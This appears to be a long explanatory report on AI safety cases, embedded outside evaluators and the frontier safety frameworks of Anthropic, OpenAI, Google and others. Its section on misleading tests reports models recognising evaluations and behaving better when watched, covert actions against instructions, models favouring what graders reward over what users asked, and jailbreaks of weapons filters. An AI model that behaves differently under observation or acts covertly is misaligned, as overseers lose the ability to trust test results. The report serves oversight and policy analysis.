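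METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The distinction between a report's argument and its conclusion matters because a reviewer who passes a weak case whose conclusion happens to be right, as people did for years with the Nimrod, will probably also pass the next weak case.

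### What developers and governments have written so far

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made safety cases a research priority in 2024. Its researchers have since published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, and a sketch of an argument that a developer can control an AI agent it does not trust. These documents show what a safety case might look like, but they do not certify a real system.

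Feakins and colleagues find a basic flaw in the template about hacking. It gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. In the pool example, this would be like presenting the drill results without explaining how they relate to drowning.

Feakins and colleagues' larger complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. Developers mostly test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests confirm only part of that safety. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the model is retired. It would cover choices such as what to leave out of the training data and whether a new design is worth adopting if it makes the model's reasoning harder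 to read.

AI developers can't fully copy the engine builders, because they don't understand how their design choices produce a model's behaviour. They have to rely more on tests, but they could also record their early decisions and the reasons for them, which would help a reviewer see what the developers had overlooked.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed moving the check earlier, by requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misbehaviour. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the documents it produces now may fall well short of a full safety case.

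*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to share their safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Unlike an oil company, which has to persuade the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an AI developer that writes a safety case voluntarily doesn't have to persuade anyone outside the company.

### When tests mislead

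All four types of argument depend on tests, and tests can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A model may score poorly only because the testers allowed too few attempts or used weak tools.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if it were given a random test and a random real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

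A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often included statements that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

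According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Apollo Research saw no flagrant misbehaviour in early tests of the model. However, the model's outputs referred so often to being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a related finding from Apollo's work with OpenAI, that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over what the user asked for.

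Running more tests of the same kind does not correct for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. In 1,000 tests, it will misbehave about ten times, so the testers will estimate a rate of 1%. If it recognises 99% of tests, they will probably see no misbehaviour.

Trustworthiness arguments are weakened most, because their main evidence is good behaviour in tests. An inability argument is weakened if the model deliberately hides what it can do. A control argument is affected less, since the red team can instruct or train the model to attack the safeguards, although a model that held back would still make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Developers can also build tests from records of real use, read the model's reasoning and monitor the model after release.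 Monitoring real use avoids the problem best, but it detects danger only after people have started to rely on the model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer has reasons to interpret ambiguous results in its own favour, so outsiders should check those results. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such groups could usually examine the model but not how the company operated. From February to March 2026, METR went further and assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

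In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge. The two companies then negotiated over the details, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

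Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) explains that the six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories it set in advance.

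OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares to contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail.

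The table compares four arrangements, including the one under which METR worked at Anthropic before and during the October announcement.

| Arrangement | Access | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews over eleven weeks | Any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, terms of 15 October | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs |
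| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records | Confidential information, and anything based on talks with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

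OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. This is reasonable when a report describes a security hole the company has not yet fixed, but less so if the delay lasts until after a release.

OpenAI's arrangements are the more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI's limits might leave it unable to tell whether the models could act against users. The rule on internal-only models is a particular weakness because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before anyone outside sees it.

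The evaluators have some protection. Apollo's terms do not allow OpenAI to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. METR, Apollo and Transluce can all say publicly when missing information affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, which has power over the company.

### What redactions can hide

METR's first long stay at Anthropic shows how much redactions can matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff there and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses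 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR could still disagree with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully judge which of the two is right.

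A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the complete report on acceleration. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. There is a safety argument for the refusal as well as a commercial one, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But this argument applies only to publication, and Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

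### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside the largest banks. American bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, so secrecy alone does not make an inspection worthless. But they can demand any record and order a bank to change its practices. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything and relies mainly on publication for influence, so a redaction weakens METR far more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

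Nuclear inspectors have similar powers and tell the public more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the country, gives them free access to the site and publishes their reports. It can also order a plant to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

AI companies can refuse to give outside evaluators access, or withdraw access they have already given. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR is too close to the industry, citing METR's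 own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

Evaluators can hardly avoid these ties while so few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and an evaluator without them might miss more. The lack of authority is the stronger objection, because only a government can fix it. Inspectors who are given authority also have to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it.

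Paying evaluators raises a similar problem. METR and Transluce take no payment for their work inside the companies, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The NRC gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but the law requires them to pay, and they can't switch to a more lenient inspector. The law could likewise require AI developers to pay into a common fund, with someone else choosing each developer's evaluator.

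## What do AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to?

Outside evaluators cannot order a developer to change course, so developers themselves have written most of the rules on catastrophic risk from AI, which they publish in frontier safety frameworks. In some rules the developer promises a result, such as keeping risk below a limit, and in others only a procedure, such as testing a model and publishing a report. The difference matters because a developer can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

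### The capability-threshold method

Under nearly all the frameworks, the developer names an ability that could lead to disaster and decides how much of it would be dangerous. It then tests its models, and if one reaches that level, called the capability threshold, the developer has to add stronger safeguards or stop.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this method to biological and chemical weapons, among other dangers. A model reaches the lower of two thresholds if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. For biological weapons, testers check five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft and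 cannot release it without safeguards against misuse.

The method lets a developer prepare for a danger without predicting when it will arrive. It also lets the developer avoid applying safeguards to weak models that do not need them.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies, including these three, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The three companies' current frameworks are weaker than that promise, in different ways.

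### Anthropic's plans and its advice to everyone else

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) ruled out training or releasing any model that could cause a catastrophe, unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. This version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, on the grounds that one careful company cannot keep the total risk low by itself.

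| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones, including filters and controls on access | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
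| Replacing the rare experts needed to make new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and propose ways for governments to detect such threats early | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, which would probably take much better security |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Publish the evidence, the monitoring practices and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that no system will carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
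| Automating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test models' alignment systematically | Make a strong argument that not even a leading state or the company's own staff could use the models to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons, but it says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI advanced enough to automate research. Its promises are therefore weakest for the ability it considers most far-reaching, one that could make all the other dangers arrive very quickly.

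The "strong argument" in the right-hand column is much like a safety case. It replaces the AI Safety Levels in earlier versions of the policy, which came with lists of required controls. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its current safeguards but found such lists too rigid for future models. It accepts that an argument one developer considers strong may look weak to another, and would like third parties to decide which arguments are good enough. Until then, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide for Anthropic's own models.

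### What Anthropic has to publish

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The report must cover the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. This test replaces the one in the 2025 policy, in which Anthropic promised to keep risk below an acceptable level. HSE, the British safety regulator, uses both tests.

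Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of such an argument. Its case on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely", and that, if it exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the catastrophic harm. These phrases could cover a wide range of probabilities. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 5%, with the same 60% for the safeguards, the chance is 2%.

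Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and also leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has reached the threshold for automated research. Whether outsiders must check that conclusion therefore depends on the conclusion itself. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold show that such conclusions can be disputed. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can ask for a review of any Risk Report, regardless of what Anthropic concludes.

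Other parts of the policy make it harder to hide a problem. At least 200 employees must see the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it does not judge whether the results were safe.

Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals called a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments, but some are specific enough to check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to develop an in-house method of getting past its weapons filters that worked at least as well as the hundreds of people in its public reward scheme. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported that it had finished on 6 October 2026. Anthropic assessed its own work, but a goal with a deadline and a stated comparison is still easier to hold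 it to than a promise to be careful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a newer goal is to propose policies on the speed of AI research.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomes the Risk Reports and the Roadmap but notes that both still depend largely on self-reporting. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

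### When has AI progress doubled?

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

Developers improve their models partly by using more computing power and partly by using it more efficiently. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effect is the same as using 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power with the old methods, which Anthropic calls a nine-fold effective scale-up. If the rate of progress doubles, developers make two such years' progress in one. Each year's gain multiplies the previous one, so the effective scale-up is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

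Making researchers twice as productive would probably not be enough. AI can help them find better methods, but it cannot quickly build more data centres. If computing power only tripled, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold (81/3) instead of three-fold. Researchers would then need to make three normal years of efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would have expected and with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. In July it added that AI's contribution does not count if the overall pace stays the same. Suppose the normal pace is a nine-fold scale-up a year, and a chip shortage would have cut it to three-fold, at which rate a nine-fold scale-up takes two years. If AI tools brought the pace back to nine-fold, they would have doubled it, but Anthropic would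 not treat the threshold as reached.

Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might well continue without speeding up, which is plausible while the shortage lasts. But if the shortage ended, progress could jump to 81-fold a year, and Anthropic would have to put its safeguards in place after the acceleration had begun. Anthropic accepts in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but it does not set any.

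The definition already matters. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which puts the company close to this line. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

### Nine versions in under three years

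Anthropic has revised its safety policy eight times since 2023, making it stricter in some ways and looser in others. In April 2026, for example, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But several earlier changes relaxed a rule that the company had found hard to follow.

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one set of tests three days late. The policy had allowed three months between tests, and the new version allowed six. Anthropic says the three-month rule pushed teams to test frequently when they should have been improving their methods, and that the delay in this case produced better results. The company may also have been excusing itself, and outsiders could not have judged between these explanations if it had not admitted the delay.

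The first version also included a safety margin, with tests meant to give warning while a model was still a six-fold scale-up short of the danger. That would give about ten months' notice at a normal pace of nine-fold a year, and about five months at the doubled pace of 81-fold. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024, saying that nobody could yet predict with confidence how large it should be. That is a good reason not to rely on the six-fold figure, but a rough margin would still be better than none, especially when progress is speeding up.

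In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its third level of security to protect against skilled insiders. It argued that the main biological danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from an employee stealing the model.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework, now in its second version, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High for a model that makes existing kinds of severe harm significantly more likely and Critical for one that creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model would be High if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards for a High model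 before release, and for a Critical model while it is still in development.

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but OpenAI doesn't set a maximum probability, so this could mean one chance in 100 a year or one in 100,000. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from 2025, praises the second version's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the text "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

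OpenAI's criteria for choosing which abilities to track can also exclude a danger because testers do not know how to measure it, since one criterion is that the ability must be measurable. OpenAI put models' abilities to copy themselves, resist shutdown or undermine their own safeguards in a separate list of "research categories", partly because it thought the scenarios and tests were not ready. Research on these abilities continues, but they have no High or Critical thresholds.

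OpenAI has the clearest rule for stopping development. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not contain that standard. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but its Astra model reached it first, in cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026. The announcement itself described the stronger safeguards and still referred readers to the April 2025 framework.

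OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that most of the existing text dated from 2023 and that models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

OpenAI's most concrete safety rules are in a blog post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), rather than in its framework. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power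 as the work it covers. OpenAI could drop these rules without amending its framework.

Some of the criticism of the second version of OpenAI's framework rests on a change in what the risk labels mean. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models. The 2023 version graded the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the 2025 version grades a model's abilities before safeguards are applied, so a High model with good safeguards might have counted as medium under the old system. OpenAI did narrow the framework in other ways. It removed political persuasion and gave lower priority to safety drills, which it replaced with continuous attacks by testers.

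The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, decides on releases. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders choose its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also applies to Google DeepMind's models, uses critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and automated AI research.

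In April 2026, Google added tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight so well that Google "cannot rule out" a serious loss of human control. Google then has to reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside the company.

Google has the most explicit safety margin of the three. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level, because a model might otherwise pass that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. Google can respond by moving the threshold if it decides that the model is still far from dangerous. This is reasonable because a test can turn out to be too easy, but it resembles how NASA revised its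 idea of a warning sign each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged O-rings.

Before Google releases a model at a critical level, it needs a safety case showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. For automated research, it also needs one before high-risk uses inside the company. Google lists factors it may consider in judging the risk, such as how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have caused similar harm before. It gives no numerical limit for acceptable risk, and it says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

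Google's safety framework doesn't require the company to stop developing a model. Its safeguards against misuse apply only to releases outside the company, so the only condition on further development is adequate security for the model's weights. For a model that could fully automate a research team's work, Google recommends the fourth of RAND's five security levels, but says the whole field has to adopt it.

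### The three frameworks side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | No number; the company explains whether benefits justify the risk | No number; safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | No number; remaining risk must be "acceptable" |
| Safety margin | No fixed margin since 2024 | No fixed margin; OpenAI treats a test result as the least a model can do | Alert thresholds, which Google can move |
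| Trigger for halting | Delay is compulsory only in certain competitive situations | A model at the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None stated; development needs adequate security |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the trust | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can overrule | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
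| Outside review | Compulsory for some heavily redacted reports, or if the trust asks | If OpenAI thinks it worthwhile and feasible | If Google thinks it appropriate |
| Amendment | Board approves after consulting the trust; eight revisions since 2023 | Company leaders decide after internal advice; one major revision since 2023 | Internal bodies review the text at least yearly; three revisions since 2024 |

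The number of revisions is a poor measure of how firm a framework is. OpenAI has changed its text least, but as a result its rules for Critical models are outside the framework. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of most revisions, so anyone can see what it removed.

Anthropic can also stop when its policy does not require it to. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November.

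The companies also set different thresholds, so the same acceleration in AI research could oblige one company to act and leave another free to carry on. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement applies if a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. On Anthropic's example scale, its threshold is an 81-fold scale-up in a year, while progress at five times the normal pace would be 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or about 59,000-fold. OpenAI could also reach its Critical level sooner by building an AI agent that was better at research than any human scientist. Google's lower threshold applies once AI has made progress "substantially" faster than before, but Google gives no figure.

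### Meta, xAI and a Chinese framework

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, was based on possible disasters rather than model abilities. Meta described ways a cyberattack or a weapon could cause a catastrophe, then asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. If it would, and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop development. If the model would help significantly but not uniquely enable the scenario, Meta would not release it. The word "uniquely" makes the condition for stopping development hard to meet, because if two models could each make the same attack possible, neither might qualify.

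xAI used numbers in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It would accept a model for release if the model answered fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about biological and chemical weapons. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, the model had to lie less than half the time. Outsiders can check limits like these, which is a real advantage. But they apply to test scores and not to the chance of harm, and a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

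In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that developers must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Assessors consider where people will use the model and who might misuse it, as well as what it can do, which partly addresses Ziosi and colleagues' objection to thresholds based on ability alone.

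### How outsiders score the frameworks

SaferAI, the non-profit that modelled AI-assisted cybercrime, published the most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in December 2025. Its researchers scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify and analyse risks, what they do about them and who is responsible.

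The 12 frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all of them would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved a great deal by copying each other, but much of what SaferAI wanted was in none of them. Almost no company had set a numerical risk tolerance, defined the level of AI capability at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

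The study scored companies' written frameworks rather than their behaviour, so a careless company with a well-written framework might outscore a careful one with a short framework. Two of its researchers, Campos and Papadatos, had also proposed the framework in which developers start from a numerical risk tolerance, so the scores partly reflect how closely companies follow that approach, though nuclear and aviation regulators also set numerical limits. The study predates Anthropic's rewrite and Google's latest version, but neither added a numerical tolerance.

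The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* assesses companies' conduct as well as their written policies. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five (Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies) got a D or lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems at least as capable as people. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the SaferAI researchers reached a similarly low opinion by a different method.

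### Why the wording is flexible

The developers have serious reasons for avoiding precise rules. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability to survive and copy itself. By 2024, the company had decided that this level did not warrant those safeguards. It also found that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or warn of danger too early, and that detailed methods soon went out of date. Google similarly says that it cannot always tell which safeguards will suit a model more advanced than any that exists.

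A bad rule can also do harm. If a threshold is far too low, a company that follows it will spend money and staff time on safeguards that protect nobody, and its employees will learn to treat thresholds as a nuisance.

But flexible wording lets a developer set its criteria after it has seen the results. A developer that promises a "strong argument" or an "acceptable" risk decides what those words mean when the model is finished, the money is spent and competitors are close behind, so it will be tempted to interpret them loosely. It could remove some of that temptation and keep most of the flexibility by limiting when it can change its commitments. For example, it could promise not to relax a threshold while one of its models is close to reaching it, or to relax it only if an outside body agrees.

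### Can anyone enforce a framework?

The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some are now legally enforceable. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice make similar commitments.

The three companies' main frameworks are not necessarily the documents that these laws cover. Anthropic deals with California's requirements in a separate compliance framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and European rules, while OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The separation is partly practical, because the thresholds differ. California counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than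 50 people in one incident or cause more than $1 billion of damage, whereas OpenAI's threshold is thousands of casualties. Separate documents also let a company go further in its voluntary framework than the law requires, without risking a fine each time it falls short.

Even where the law applies, how much a regulator can enforce depends on what the company wrote. A regulator can easily show that a Risk Report came out a month late, but would have much more trouble showing that a company's safeguards had not reduced a risk to an "acceptable" level.

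## What did companies do when their models reached the thresholds?

Anyone can compare what a company wrote in its framework with what it later did, even if a regulator would struggle to enforce a word such as "acceptable". Anthropic reached a threshold, or thought it might have, in May 2025 and again in November 2026. OpenAI did so in August 2026, weeks after some of its models had broken into another company's systems. Both companies had to act before they knew how dangerous their models were, so their responses depended heavily on how they handled that uncertainty.

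### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 and could not tell whether the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. Anthropic's policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for any model that could do so. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy also required them for any model that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so the developer had the burden of proof.

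There was good reason to be unsure whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous best, on tasks that stand in for parts of making a weapon. Some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. But such tasks only approximate a real attempt, and Anthropic found that judging a model takes longer the closer it gets to a threshold. Anthropic first concluded, as its policy required, that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. It then released the model on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards, while it was still studying whether they were needed.

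The main new safeguard was a set of AI models that filtered requests and answers in real time to block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also used slower monitoring to find harmful conversations that the filters had missed, and it paid outsiders who found ways past the filters. It concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods that work reliably across many questions, because experts had advised that an amateur would need prolonged help to make a weapon. Someone who tricked the model into revealing a single fact would therefore gain little.

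Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave its systems. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit helps no matter how the thief got in, though Anthropic described its first version as preliminary.

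Anthropic started work on stronger safeguards early enough to have them ready when a model might need them. Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was safely below the threshold but had improved on some of the weapons tasks. Anthropic then decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next leading model, whether or not that model turned out to need them. The Thames planners take the same approach to river walls, which builders have to finish before the barrier reaches its limit. A company that waits for a clear test result before preparing safeguards has to choose between delaying the release and releasing the model without them.

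The precaution's drawbacks were also small compared with the possible harm. The filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but Anthropic could switch them off if Opus 4 proved harmless. Suppose that lacking necessary safeguards would do 100 times as much harm as having unnecessary ones. The safeguards are then worthwhile if there is more than about a 1% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic would have had trouble arguing that the chance was lower.

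It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would have followed the rule under commercial pressure, because the safeguards were ready and the release went ahead. The company had also just made the standard easier to meet, with a version of the policy that no longer required protection against skilled insiders and took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. It had an argument for the change, but outsiders cannot know whether it would have met the old standard in time. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written as news of the model broke, pointed out that the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI and that policies like Anthropic's were voluntary.

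The policy also contained a more demanding promise to pause. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to stop both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in binding the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The ASL-3 case therefore shows that Anthropic would accept a modest burden because of uncertainty, but not that it would have accepted a large one.

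### The break-in at Hugging Face

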